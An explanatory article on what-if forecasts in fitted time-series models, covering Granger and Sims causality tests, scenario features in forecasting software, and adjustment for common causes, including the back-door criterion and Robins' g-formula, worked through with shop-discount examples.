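# What-if forecasts: changing a causal input in a fitted time-series model, and what Granger causality can justify

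## What a what-if forecast is and how it is computed

A what-if forecast is a forecast that an analyst computes a second time after replacing the future values of one of its inputs. Retailers make such forecasts for prices, central banks for interest rates, and climate economists for temperatures. The analyst often interprets the difference between the new forecast and the original as an effect, such as the effect of a lower price on sales or of a higher interest rate on inflation. Whether that interpretation is sound depends on how the past data came about, and the fitted model does not contain that information. Many analysts try to justify the interpretation with a Granger causality test, which checks whether past values of one series improve the forecast of another.

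Nixtla's documentation for its forecasting model, TimeGPT, includes a typical example. The data are several years of daily sales and prices for one food product in ten American stores. TimeGPT forecasts the last 28 days at the recorded prices, then twice more with prices 5% higher and 5% lower. Forecast demand is higher when prices are lower, as most shopkeepers would expect. A manager will want to know whether a real price cut would bring in the extra sales.

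The target is the series the analyst forecasts, here sales. The driver is the input whose future values the analyst changes, here price. The baseline is the forecast under the driver's original path, and the scenario difference is the what-if forecast minus the baseline. Hendry and Pretis (2023), in *Analysing differences between scenarios*, distinguish a scenario, which concerns a future that is still open, from a counterfactual, which concerns an outcome that can no longer happen because something else did. They also distinguish it from a plain forecast, which anyone can later check against what happened. Only one path of the driver will come true, so nobody can observe a scenario difference directly. A good record of forecast accuracy therefore does not show that the differences are right.

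### The computation

To compute a scenario difference, the analyst fits the model to past data and supplies a baseline path for the driver over the forecast period. This path can be an existing price list, the latest value held constant, or a separate forecast of the driver. Running the model on this path gives the baseline forecast. The analyst then edits the path, runs the same model again without refitting it, and subtracts the baseline forecast from the new one.

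A model with one driver and a memory of one period is enough to show what happens:

y(t) = b0 + b1·x(t) + L·y(t−1) + e(t)

Here y is the target, x is the driver, and e is the error, the part of y that x and y's previous value don't account for. The coefficient b1 is the immediate response of y to a one-unit change in x. L, which lies between −1 and 1, is the share of y's level in one period that carries over into the next. Hendry and Pretis use this model with b1 = 0.5 and L = 0.3 and raise x by 2 in every future period. In the shop example, let x be the discount in percentage points and y the weekly sales in hundreds of units, both measured from their usual levels, so that b0 is zero. The shop is considering permanently increasing the discount by two points, starting next week.

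In the first week, the deeper discount adds 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 to the forecast. In the second week it adds 1.0 again, and 0.3 of the first week's gain carries over, for a total of 1.3. The third week gives 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.3 = 1.39. Each weekly increase is 0.3 times the one before, so the difference levels off at 1.0 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. For a change of size d, the difference after n weeks is b1·d·(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹). A discount that lasted only one week would add 1.0, then 0.3, then 0.09, shrinking toward zero. Because the effect depends on how long the change lasts, the analyst has to specify its duration.

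The table below shows the results of running the model from two starting points, an ordinary week and an exceptional week in which the shop sold 1,000 more units than usual.

| Weeks ahead | Baseline after an ordinary week | What-if forecast | Baseline after an exceptional week | What-if forecast | Scenario difference in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
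| 2 | 0.00 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 1.39 | 0.27 | 1.66 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.42 | 0.08 | 1.50 | 1.42 |

The forecasts differ a good deal between the two cases, but the scenario difference is the same. Last week's sales enter the baseline and the what-if forecast through the same term, L·y, so subtraction removes it. Hendry and Pretis note that this holds even if the analyst has measured the starting value wrongly. The error term cancels in the same way. Forecasts normally set future errors to their average of zero, but if the analyst adds a snowstorm that cuts the first week's sales by 4, both forecasts fall by 4 that week and by 1.2 the next. The cancellation depends on the model being linear. In a model of percentage changes, the same discount adds more units in a busy week than in a slow one, so the scenario difference depends on the starting level.

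The remaining curve is smooth and depends on only two estimated numbers, b1 and L, but its smoothness is not itself evidence for the forecast. Hendry and Pretis show that, in a linear model with one driver, testing whether the scenario difference is zero is the same as testing whether b1 is zero, whatever the size of the change. With the 50 observations in their example, b1 has a standard error of about 0.14, so an estimate of 0.5 is about 3.5 standard errors from zero. A discount two points deeper gives a first-week difference of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.28, and one twenty points deeper gives 10 with a standard error of 2.8, so the ratio is about 3.5 in both cases. Running more scenarios therefore adds no evidence beyond the fitted coefficient, and whether the scenario difference is a causal effect depends on what b1 measures.

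### Seeing and setting

A coefficient like b1 describes how the target moved with the driver in past data. It directly supports a conditional forecast, E[y | x], which is the value we expect for the target when we observe the driver taking certain values. An intervention instead sets the driver from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. The expected result is written E[y | do(x)], in notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

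A driver can help forecast a target without affecting it if the two share a common cause. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos (2018), in *Correlation, causation and forecasting*, give the example of a beach resort where monthly ice-cream sales forecast drownings reasonably well. On hot days people eat more ice cream and are also more likely to swim. A lifeguard could sensibly use ice-cream sales to plan staffing, but closing the kiosks would not prevent any drownings.

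The shop's model can go wrong in the same way, and the data may not reveal the error. Suppose that in one shop a point of discount adds 0.5 to sales. In another shop customers ignore discounts, but the manager tends to offer them in weeks when a nearby fair will bring a crowd. Let the crowd vary from week to week with a variance of 1, let the discount equal the crowd plus an unrelated random part that also has a variance of 1, and let sales equal the crowd plus 0.3 of last week's sales plus an error. Half the variation in the discount then comes from the crowd, so a discount one point deeper goes with a crowd half a unit larger on average. A regression of sales on the discount and last week's sales therefore gives b1 = 0.5 and L = 0.3, as in the shop where discounts work. If all the random parts are normally distributed and the variances match, the two shops' records of discounts and sales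 have the same probability distribution, so no amount of such data can distinguish the shops.

The analyst computes 1.0, 1.3 and 1.39 for both shops. For the shop near the fair, these are correct conditional forecasts: an outsider who hears that the manager has chosen deeper discounts should expect more sales, because a crowd is probably coming. But they are wrong as estimates of what head office would achieve by ordering deeper discounts, since the true effect is zero. The calculation is the same for both questions because the model's input includes only the size of the discount, not whether somebody observed it or imposed it.

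According to *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026), if a model predicts as well as its observational data allow, the scenario difference equals the effect of the intervention plus a confounding term contributed by common causes. The confounding term is zero when the variables the model conditions on block every path through which a common cause links the driver's future values to the target's. In the example of the shop near the fair, the intervention has no effect, so the entire scenario difference of 1.0 is confounding.

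Observing an input at some value and setting it to that value also give the same forecast when the input's past values came from outside the system. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a set of test problems for forecasting models, describes each scenario as yielding a conditional forecast and also defines an intervention as setting the inputs. Both descriptions apply because the researchers set the inputs themselves, in simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. The inputs in a shop's sales records have seldom been set from outside in this way.

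The quantity an analyst needs depends on who or what will change the driver. A shop that expects a hot week needs a conditional forecast. Nobody sets the temperature, and whatever usually accompanies heat, such as school holidays or a crowded beach, will presumably accompany it this time, so the forecast should include its contribution. The same shop choosing a price needs the effect of an intervention, because the manager's decision replaces the usual reasons for price changes. Nixtla lists two: retailers mark down products that sell slowly, and they time promotions to the seasons. Markdowns of slow sellers make price cuts look less effective than they are, while promotions in busy seasons make them look more effective, so the scenario difference can understate or overstate the effect. *From algorithms to action* (2024), a paper on prediction models in cancer care, makes the same point about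 medicine. These models predict the chance of an outcome assuming that doctors keep choosing treatments as they have before, and a new treatment policy breaks that assumption.

The simple recursion can get even a conditional forecast wrong. If slow sales lead to later markdowns, a markdown in week three is evidence that sales were slow in weeks one and two, but the recursion doesn't use this evidence. Econometricians distinguish degrees of exogeneity, meaning determination from outside the model, partly to identify such cases.

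A mediator is a variable through which the driver affects the target. For example, a discount brings more people into a shop, and the extra visitors buy things, so the number of visitors is a mediator. Suppose the model also has visitor numbers as an input, and the analyst deepens the discount but leaves visitors on their baseline path. The scenario difference then omits the extra visitors' purchases. Hendry and Pretis describe the same structure in monetary policy, where the Bank of England's interest rate affects total spending in the economy, which in turn affects inflation. Holding a mediator fixed removes a real contribution to the scenario difference, whereas holding a common cause fixed removes a false one. Both kinds of variable move with the driver in the data, so the analyst cannot tell from a correlation which kind a variable is.

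### What forecasting software offers

Software vendors have built the procedure into ordinary business tools. SAS's *Forecasting Process Summary* (updated March 2026) describes three ways to use what it calls controllable causal factors, such as price and advertising. In scenario analysis, the user sets future values for these factors and sees the resulting demand forecast. In stochastic optimization, an algorithm varies them to find the combination that maximizes profit. In goal-seeking, the user sets a sales target and the algorithm searches for prices and advertising budgets that would reach it.

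In SAS's *Working with Scenario Analysis and Goal Seeking*, the user drags points on a line chart, for example to raise the cost of materials by 10%, and applies the change. The original profit forecast stays on the chart, labeled "Baseline". For goal-seeking, the user can set upper and lower bounds on each factor. SAS's *IMSTAT Procedure (Analytics)* describes goal-seeking as a form of inverse prediction. In that procedure, inputs that the user has not marked as controllable keep their values during the search, which gives a wrong answer if one of them is a mediator.

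Goal-seeking and optimization depend more on a causal reading of the model than scenario analysis does. A scenario may describe something the user doesn't control, such as a hot week, but a recommended price is useful only if somebody sets it. In the worked model, a goal of 200 extra units next week leads to a discount four points deeper, since 2 / 0.5 = 4 with sales measured in hundreds of units. If the true effect of a point is 0.25, the four points add only 100 units. In the shop near the fair, they add none. The SAS summary assumes that its factors are causes and gives no test of whether they are.

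Demand-planning software uses the word "causal" loosely. SAP explains in its demand-planning help that a causal model rests on a close association between sales and some other variable, and that the user decides which variables to examine. Oracle's *Modify Causal Factors* lists 27 causal factors, of which a shop can set only price; the others are the twelve months of the year, the seven days of the week, a trend and six holidays.

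Dataiku, another analytics vendor, describes its tool mostly as a way to explore a model. According to its *Concept* page on what-if analysis for time series, changing an input affects later periods as well as the current one, and users can save scenarios, compare them side by side, or run them from a historical date. According to its *Interactive scoring* page, the tool works only for models with inputs whose future values the user knows in advance. Neither page mentions common causes. Researchers who study what-if tools have similarly mixed aims. *PRAXA* (Gathani, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 141 papers from visualization and human–computer interaction venues and found that about 30% used what-if analysis to interpret or debug a model, while 17% used it to assess interventions. Only 2% worked with time series.

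Some documentation warns users about relying on what-if forecasts. AWS's *createWhatIfAnalysis* page, whose example is a clothing retailer considering a 25% markdown, says that the analysis shows what the model has learned and tells readers not to base decisions on it blindly. Its reason is that forecasts may be inaccurate in novel situations, which is a separate problem from common causes. EAB, which sells analytics software to universities, does address causation. Its help page says that the what-if slider "makes assumptions regarding causalities in the data" and that results may differ greatly from the projection. Nixtla's tutorial gives the bluntest warning, saying that a scenario forecast "is not a price-effect estimate" and that a retailer should run a price experiment or a holdout test before committing to a price.

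Experiments are often too slow or expensive, and a central bank can hardly randomize its interest rate. Without an experiment, the analyst needs another justification for interpreting the scenario difference as an effect, and there are four main views of what could provide it. In the oldest view in forecasting practice, which IBM has built into a tool, a driver is a cause if its past improves the forecast of the target, given the other information used. Researchers who work with causal diagrams hold that the scenario difference is an effect once the model has adjusted for the common causes of driver and target. Hendry and other econometricians ask whether the parameters of the fitted relation stay the same when someone changes the driver. Many macroeconomists ask which shock moves the driver, because an interest rate rise in response to a boom can have different consequences from an unexpected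 one.

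## The view that a cause is what improves a forecast

In the oldest of the four views, a cause is something whose past improves the forecast of its effect. The mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed the idea in 1956. *Measures of Causality in Complex Datasets with application to financial data* (2014) quotes his definition, in which one signal is causal to another if its past helps us predict the other better than we could without it. The British econometrician Clive Granger read Wiener's paper and developed the idea into a definition and a test for economic data. Granger relied on two principles: a cause occurs before its effect, and it contains information about the effect that is not available elsewhere. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) takes these principles from a paper he published in 1988.

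The principle about timing gives this view an advantage over plain correlation. The correlation between discounts and sales is symmetric, so it cannot show which one affects the other. Forecasts can differ by direction, since last week's discount may improve the forecast of this week's sales even if last week's sales don't improve the forecast of this week's discount. Granger's *Testing for Causality* (2001), a reprint of a 1980 paper, opens with a thought experiment in which X and Y are the only two random variables in the universe, they are strongly correlated, and God tells us that X does not cause Y. The correlation is then a good reason to think that Y causes X. With discounts and sales, the order of events can rule out some causal directions in a similar way, because the future cannot cause the past.

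### The full definition and the working one

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, first defines causality for a forecaster who knows everything. Let U be all the information in the universe up to the previous period, and let U − Y be the same information without the history of one series, Y. Even the best forecast of another series, X, will have some error, and Granger writes the variance of that error as σ²(X | U). Then Y causes X if

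σ²(X | U) < σ²(X | U − Y)

By Granger's definition, Y causes X if the best forecast of X is worse without Y's history. If X also causes Y, he calls this feedback.

The definition is strong because U includes the common causes. The forecaster already knows their history, so a driver that only moves with them does not improve the forecast. At the beach resort, a lifeguard who knew everything about the weather and the crowds would learn nothing more about drownings from ice-cream sales. Granger gives a similar example in which two series are noisy readings of a third, and the third affects X one period later. Either reading counts as a cause of X when it is the only series examined with X. Once the forecaster has the third series itself, neither reading improves the forecast.

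If a shop offers the same discount every fourth week without exception, the discount can be predicted from the calendar. Its history then adds no information, so under Granger's definition the discount causes nothing. Granger concedes that this may seem contrary to common sense, but he finds it hard to think of a testable definition that would cover such series. The definition can also exclude indirect causes. Suppose a discount on Monday draws visitors on Tuesday, who come back to buy on Wednesday. A forecaster who knows Tuesday's visitor count gains nothing from knowing about Monday's discount, even though the visitors would not have come without it. Conditioning on everything removes effects that pass through mediators as well as associations produced by common causes.

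Nobody has U, which Granger calls the one "completely unreal" part of his definition, so he replaces it with D, a specified set of series that the analyst takes to contain all the relevant information. He also considers only linear forecasts and judges them by their error variance. The result is "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D". Granger warns that the analyst may find "spurious causality" between X and Y if D leaves out a series that drives both. In the terminology that *Causality Networks* (2014) sets out, a series that improves the forecast relative to a limited set is only a *prima facie* cause, meaning that it looks like a cause on the information so far.

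Replacing U with D weakens the argument a great deal, because the investigator chooses D and a different choice may lead to a different conclusion. Hendry (2017), in *Granger Causality*, reserves Granger's term for the full definition and calls what analysts test "empirical" Granger non-causality. In his view, neither a positive nor a negative test result settles whether one variable causes another in the full sense, and he complains that many studies claim Granger causality from models with only two series. He adds that a causal relation may hold for only part of the record. Under the gold standard, movements of money determined interest rates in the participating countries, but under floating exchange rates, interest rates can affect the flow of currency. An analyst who pools both periods may find a relation that describes neither period.

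### The test

To test whether a driver x Granger-causes a target y, the analyst fits two regressions to the same periods. With two lags of each series they are:

y(t) = a0 + a1·y(t−1) + a2·y(t−2) + e(t)

y(t) = a0 + a1·y(t−1) + a2·y(t−2) + c1·x(t−1) + c2·x(t−2) + u(t)

The null hypothesis is that c1 and c2 are both zero, so that the driver's past adds nothing. Extra variables never increase the residual sum of squares (RSS), the total of the squared errors in the sample, and they nearly always reduce it a little by luck. The F statistic measures whether the reduction is larger than luck would explain:

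F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / q] / [RSS₂ / (n − k)]

RSS₁ comes from the shorter regression and RSS₂ from the longer one. Here q is the number of driver lags, n the number of observations, and k the number of coefficients in the longer regression.

Suppose the analyst has 100 usable observations and the driver's lags reduce the RSS from 120 to 100. There are two driver lags and five coefficients, so F = (20 / 2) / (100 / 95) = 9.5. If the null were true and the usual regression assumptions held, F would exceed about 3.1 in 5% of samples and 9.5 in about two in 10,000. The analyst therefore rejects the null and concludes that x Granger-causes y, relative to these two series.

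Rejecting the null means the driver's past contains information about the target that the target's own past lacks. It gives little information about how far the target would move if someone changed the driver. In this example, adding the driver's past reduces the typical one-period forecast error only from 1.11 to 1.03, about 8%. Multiplying the driver by −1 would reverse the sign of its apparent effect but leave F unchanged.

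Not rejecting the null means only that the sample doesn't show such information. With 20 observations instead of 100 and the same two sums of squares, F would be 1.5, and values that large occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The test can also miss an effect that happens within a single period, since it uses only past values of the driver. In the first shop from the previous section, a discount raises sales in the same week. If discounts vary independently from week to week, last week's discount adds nothing to a forecast that already uses last week's sales, so the test will usually find no Granger causality even though discounts raise sales. Granger suggests that many such same-period relations would show a lag if people recorded the data more often.

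The standard test also assumes stationary series, whose average and variance don't drift over time. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in *Clive Granger*, recall the statistician Udny Yule's 1926 warning about random walks, which are series formed by adding up random steps. A significance test at the 5% level finds a relation between two unrelated random walks more than 70% of the time. Analysts usually convert such series to period-to-period changes before testing.

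A model can fit past data better without forecasting better, so in the 1980 paper Granger recommends testing on data that the analyst did not use to fit the model. He did this with Richard Ashley and Richard Schmalensee in a study also published in 1980. Hendry and Teräsvirta report that, to his disappointment, most users tested on the same data they had used to fit their models.

Granger also suggested interpreting the results as Bayesian evidence that raises or lowers a prior degree of belief. Suppose an analyst gives a driver a 20% chance of being a cause, and the test detects real causes 80% of the time. If sampling error alone produces a positive result for 5% of non-causes, a positive result raises the probability to 80%. If missing common causes push that rate up to 40%, the same result raises the probability only to 33%. A positive result is therefore much weaker evidence when common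 causes are often missing from D, and the F statistic doesn't measure how often they are.

### Sims's test on future values

In 1972 the American economist Christopher Sims found another test for Granger causality, in which the analyst regresses one series on the past, present and future values of another. In the shop, next week's discount cannot affect this week's sales unless customers know about it and wait. If it still helps to explain this week's sales, a likely reason is that the manager responds to slow sales with markdowns, in which case sales Granger-cause discounts. Sims called a series strictly exogenous relative to another if its future values don't help to explain the other series once the regression includes its past and present values. He proved that, for linear forecasts, discounts are strictly exogenous relative to sales exactly when sales do not Granger-cause discounts.

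Sims applied the method to money and income in the United States after the Second World War and found that money Granger-causes income. Mises Wire's *Granger Causality* quotes him as saying that the method rests on "a sophisticated version of the post hoc ergo propter hoc principle". The Latin means "after this, therefore because of this", an inference that logic textbooks treat as a fallacy.

The finding appeared to support the monetarists, who held that fluctuations in money are the main cause of business cycles. In Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger*, the economist Kevin Hoover writes that the ensuing debate clarified the concept's limits. Granger causality concerns predictability rather than control, so Sims's result did not imply that the Federal Reserve had an effective way to steer the economy.

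Granger's 1969 definition fits Hoover's description, since it depends only on how well one can predict a series and has no term for setting a variable from outside. In a 1977 book with Paul Newbold, Granger suggested "temporally related" as a description. In his 2003 Nobel lecture, he said that "many ridiculous papers" had appeared on the subject.

Chamberlain (1981), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, shows that the two definitions agree in only one direction when forecasts need not be linear. A driver that does not Granger-cause the target also satisfies Sims's condition, but a driver can satisfy Sims's condition and still Granger-cause the target. In Chamberlain's counterexample, the driver is independently +1 or −1 with equal chances in weeks one and two, and the target in week three is the product of those two values. Neither value alone helps to forecast the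 product, so the driver satisfies Sims's condition, which is applied to the driver's values one at a time. Both values together determine the product exactly, so the driver Granger-causes the target.

The two definitions agree again if all the values are jointly normal. They also agree if the analyst conditions on the driver's own past in Sims's version, provided the influence of the distant past dies out. Chamberlain also warns that if the true relation is curved and the analyst fits a straight line, the driver's past may seem to improve the forecast only because it helps correct the poor approximation.

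For a conditional forecast several weeks ahead, it can be more useful to test whether the target (sales) Granger-causes the driver (discounts). The recursion in the previous section can give wrong forecasts if sales influence later discounts, and Hendry notes that the absence of this feedback is part of the definition of strong exogeneity. A Granger test can therefore reveal a problem with the recursion, even though it cannot establish that discounts raise sales.

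### From a test to a what-if tool

An analyst with many series can apply Granger's idea to all of them, drawing an arrow from one series to another wherever the past of the first helps to forecast the second. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) credits the formal definition of such graphs to the statisticians Rainer Dahlhaus and Michael Eichler. Arnold, Liu and Abe (2007) presented graphical Granger methods at a data-mining conference in *Temporal causal modeling with graphical granger methods*. False positives are a serious problem with so many series. A hundred series form 9,900 ordered pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 495 arrows even if all the series were unrelated.

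IBM's statistics package, SPSS, has a procedure called "temporal causal modeling". In the manual for SPSS Forecasting 28, IBM explains that "causal" refers to Granger causality. It says that one series, X, Granger-causes another, Y, if past values of both give a better model of Y than past values of Y alone. This definition leaves out Granger's requirement to take account of all other relevant information.

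The user first chooses the targets and candidate inputs. For each target, SPSS builds a model that always contains the target's own past, then searches for the best set of inputs. The user can cap the number of inputs at 1 to 20, counting the target. The model uses past values of each input, by default twelve lags for monthly data. The output includes an F statistic for every input and a diagram of the whole system, with thicker lines for more significant relations. An analyst should interpret these F statistics with caution, because inputs tend to look more significant when tested on the same data used to select them.

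Such models also need long records. IBM's *Temporal Causal Models*, a help page for its SPSS Modeler software, states that building a model with L lags and K predictors requires more than L + KL + 1 data points. With twelve lags and five predictors, the minimum is more than 73 monthly observations, or just over six years of data.

To run a what-if forecast, the user saves the fitted system and opens it in a separate scenario procedure. The user then sets the scenario period, picks the driver, which IBM calls the root series, and enters new values or a formula. IBM's example is `advertising*1.2`, which raises advertising by 20%. SPSS computes new predictions for the targets that have advertising as a direct input. It can then do the same for the targets that depend on those, for up to five levels. The first prediction comes one period after the scenario begins, so a monthly scenario starting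 in November has its first prediction in December.

Suppose advertising is normally 100 units a month. In the fitted models, each extra unit adds 0.5 visitors the next month, and each extra visitor adds 0.4 sales the month after that. One month of advertising at 120 then adds 10 visitors in the second month and 4 sales in the third. The software includes the contribution of the mediator, visitors, by calculating each step in turn, so an error in one step also affects the later ones. If half of the 0.5 arises because the firm advertises just before busy seasons, the true gain is 2 sales rather than 4.

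IBM illustrates the scenario procedure with a decision maker who has used temporal causal modeling to find a controllable metric that affects important performance indicators. The decision maker then runs scenarios to investigate the effect of changing the metric. But the fitted model establishes only that the metric's past values improve the forecasts, under whatever conditions moved the metric in the past. *Granger Causality*, from the statistics package EViews, describes the same test more carefully, saying that it measures "precedence and information content" and that a positive result alone does not show causation as people ordinarily understand the word.

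An SPSS user who suspects a common cause can enter it as a "forced input", which the software includes in the model for every target. This adds to the set D one more piece of the information that Granger's full definition requires. The software cannot supply a common cause that is missing from the data, so the user has to identify it and have a record of it.

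## The view that effects are found by adjusting for common causes

The second view of what justifies a causal reading gives analysts a way to decide which common causes to include in a model. This view comes from medical statistics and computer science rather than forecasting. It defines the effect of a driver as what would happen to the target if somebody set the driver. Estimating this effect from records of a time when nobody set the driver requires assumptions that connect the two situations. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the epidemiologist James Robins and the statistician Philip Dawid each developed a version of this view, and *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models* (Eichler and Didelez, 2007) extended it to time series.

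### Interventions and regimes

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, describes a system with one equation per variable. Each equation gives its variable's value in terms of that variable's direct causes and a random disturbance. To represent an intervention, he deletes the equation for the variable being set, substitutes the chosen value, and keeps the other equations. He traces the idea of deleting equations to a 1960 paper by Robert Strotz and Herman Wold.

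In the shop near the fair, one equation determines the discount and another determines sales. If head office orders a deeper discount, that order replaces the discount equation but leaves the sales equation as it was. Sales don't change, because the discount doesn't appear in the sales equation.

Eichler and Didelez call each way the driver's value can arise a regime. In the idle regime nobody intervenes, and the manager sets discounts as usual. Head office could instead fix next week's discount at 10%. It could also impose a rule that depends on the past, such as 10% off whenever sales fell the week before, or draw the discount at random from known probabilities. A what-if forecast usually uses data from the idle regime to predict the target under a fixed value. A price experiment produces data from the random regime.

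Two assumptions connect the regimes. First, setting the driver in a given week must not change the earlier history or the other series' values in that week. Second, everything after that week must follow the same probabilities as in the idle regime, given the full record so far, including the driver's new value. Together, these assumptions mean that the intervention changes how the driver gets its value but no other conditional distribution.

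Dawid and Didelez (2010), in *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies*, call a closely related condition "stability" and show how it can fail. Suppose a school selects pupils for extra tutoring at home. The selection brings new procedures and expectations into the family, which would probably differ if the pupil had asked for the tutoring. Records of pupils who asked may then be a poor guide to what the school's programme would achieve. Similarly, a discount that head office orders may come with posters and a radio campaign that the manager's own discounts never had.

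The assumptions refer to all the relevant series, including unrecorded ones. In the shop near the fair, they fail if the system includes only discounts and sales, because a discount predicts a crowd when the manager chooses it but not when head office does. They become plausible once the system also includes the crowd.

They also rule out effects within a single period, so they don't fit a discount that raises sales in the same week. Dawid and Didelez's version avoids this problem by listing events in the order they happen. The manager sets the discount on Monday and counts the week's sales on Saturday, so the sales come after the discount even though both have the same date in a weekly table.

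### What Granger noncausality implies

Under these assumptions, a negative Granger result has a causal meaning. If the driver's past does not help to forecast the target one period ahead, given the past of every other series in the system, then setting the driver this week has no effect on the target next week. The intervention changes only the driver's value in the record, and next week's target depends on the record in the usual way, which does not involve the driver. Eichler and Didelez require that the driver not help to forecast any aspect of the target's distribution, which is stricter than Granger's condition on the error variance. They describe a positive result only as "potentially" causal.

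The negative result covers a single step. Let x be the discount, m the number of visitors and y sales, all measured from their usual levels:

m(t) = 0.5·x(t−1) + error

y(t) = 0.4·m(t−1) + error

If the shop deepens the discount by one point for one week, visitors rise by 0.5 the following week, and sales rise by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 the week after that. But the discount is Granger-noncausal for sales one week ahead once the forecaster has the visitor numbers, so in a regression of sales on the past of all three series, the true coefficients on the discount are zero. An analyst who drops the discount for that reason computes a scenario difference of zero.

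Without the visitor numbers, the same data give the opposite test result. Substituting the first equation into the second gives y(t) = 0.2·x(t−2) plus errors, so a test with two lags will find that the discount Granger-causes sales if the sample is large enough. The effect of the discount is 0.2 in either case. Li, Ernest and Bühlmann (2016) explain in *Nonparametric causal inference from observational time series through marginal integration* that Granger causality measures a direct effect, while an intervention has a total effect, which includes any effects through mediators.

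Eichler and Didelez draw an arrow from one series to another unless the first is Granger-noncausal for the second, given the rest of the system. If no chain of arrows leads from the driver to the target, the driver has no effect on the target at any horizon. Here a chain runs from discount to visitors to sales, so the missing arrow from discount to sales rules out only an effect in the next week.

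### Which series to adjust for

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. A back-door path connects the driver to the target but begins with an arrow pointing into the driver, as in discount ← fair → sales. Pearl's back-door criterion accepts a set of variables z as an adjustment set if z contains nothing that the driver affects and blocks every back-door path. The effect then follows from ordinary data:

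P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z)·P(z)

The sum runs over the possible values of z. Suppose the fair is open in half of all weeks, and the shop sells 300 units in fair weeks and 100 in others. A discount adds 20 units in either case. The manager discounts in 80% of fair weeks and 20% of other weeks. Average sales are then 0.8 × 320 + 0.2 × 120 = 280 in discount weeks and 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 100 = 140 in the rest, a difference of 140. The formula gives fair weeks and other weeks equal weight in both averages, because half of all weeks have a fair regardless of whether head office orders a discount. The averages become 220 with a discount and 200 without, and the difference of 20 is the discount's true effect.

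Adjusting for every available variable is unsafe because some adjustments introduce bias. Conditioning on a common cause, or on a variable in the middle of a chain, blocks a path, but conditioning on a variable where two arrows meet opens one. Suppose the manager discounts when the stockroom is full, and staff work overtime when the stockroom is full or a local festival is coming. Festivals also raise sales. Stock levels and festivals are unrelated, but among weeks with a lot of overtime, a full stockroom makes a festival less likely, since it already explains the overtime. An analyst who adjusts for overtime but not for stock or festivals therefore underestimates the effect of discounts.

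Eichler and Didelez's back-door theorem applies the same reasoning to whole series. Their diagram has one node per series rather than one per week. A dashed line joins two series that still move together within a period after the forecaster accounts for the past, which may indicate a hidden variable. A set of recorded series is enough to adjust for if its history blocks every back-door path from the driver into the target, or into any series with a chain of arrows to the target. The analyst can then take the histories as they occurred, replace the driver's latest value, forecast the target with a model fitted to observational data, and average the results. In a linear model, the effect of a one-unit change is the coefficient on the driver's latest value in the forecast for the chosen horizon. That coefficient is also the scenario difference for a one-period change, so the theorem gives conditions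 under which the difference is a causal effect.

A fitted model can meet these conditions for one driver and fail them for another. Keep the chain from discounts to visitors to sales, and add an unrecorded local event that raises visitors by 1 a week later and sales by 1 the week after that. If all the random parts have equal variance, the algebra that Eichler and Didelez give for this structure leads to the following sales equation:

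y(t) = 0.9·m(t−1) − 0.25·x(t−2) + error

The coefficient on visitors is 0.9 rather than 0.4 because a busy week suggests that an event is under way. Discounts have no direct effect on sales, but their coefficient is −0.25 because visitors who came for a discount are not evidence of an event, and the negative term corrects for counting them as if they were. A Granger test on a long record would therefore find a negative link from discounts to sales. The model still gives the correct two-week effect of a discount: 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.2. This would hold even if the manager chose discounts by looking at last week's visitor numbers, since the model includes them. But for an intervention on visitors, such as hiring a bus to bring them in, the model gives an effect of 0.9, while the true effect is 0.4.

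If there are no hidden series and no effects within a period, the analyst doesn't need a causal diagram. Li and colleagues show that adjusting for the recent past of all the series is then enough, provided it goes back at least as far as past values directly affect present ones. Causes precede effects, so this past includes everything that could have influenced both the driver and the target. Their method also works for curved relationships, but it needs more data. Its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of observations, so halving the error takes nearly six times as many observations, compared with four times in an ordinary linear regression.

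If series can affect each other within a period, proponents of this view also adjust for the other series' values in the same period as the driver. Some of those values may be mediators, and adjusting for them can remove part of the effect, so the estimated size is unreliable. Under further assumptions, a nonzero result still shows that the driver has some effect.

### Holding the driver on a path

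Most what-if forecasts change the driver for several periods, and there may be no single adjustment that works for all of them. If a manager looks at visitor numbers before deciding whether to discount again, those numbers can be a mediator of this week's discount and a common cause of next week's discount and the outcome. Neither leaving them out nor holding them fixed gives the right answer.

Robins encountered this problem in studies of workers exposed to poisons. Disabled workers tend to leave their jobs, and people who leave are no longer exposed, so employment status affects later exposure and also predicts death. If earlier exposure contributed to the disability, standard methods may underestimate the harm whether or not the analyst adjusts for employment status. In *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986), Robins reanalysed the records of copper smelter workers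 exposed to arsenic. He found that arsenic raised deaths from lung cancer and from all causes, effects that the standard methods had failed to detect.

His solution, now known as the g-formula, adjusts one period at a time. For two periods it is

E[y | do(x₁, x₂)] = Σ P(m | x₁)·E[y | x₁, m, x₂]

where x₁ and x₂ are the driver's values and m is what the manager observes between them. The formula lets m respond to the first discount but ignores how the manager would have reacted to m, because the plan has already fixed the second discount.

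For example, suppose the shop is busy with probability 70% after a first discount and 30% otherwise. The manager gives a second discount in 20% of busy weeks and 80% of quiet ones. Final sales are 100 units, plus 50 if the shop was busy and another 20 if there was a second discount. With discounts in both periods, the formula gives average sales of 0.7 × 170 + 0.3 × 120 = 155. With none, it gives 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 100 = 115. If nothing unrecorded affects both discounts and sales, the two discounts together raise average sales by 40 units.

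| Method | Estimated gain from two discounts |
|---|---|
| Compare periods with two discounts to periods with none | 7 |
| Make the same comparison among equally busy periods | 20 |
| Apply the g-formula | 40 |

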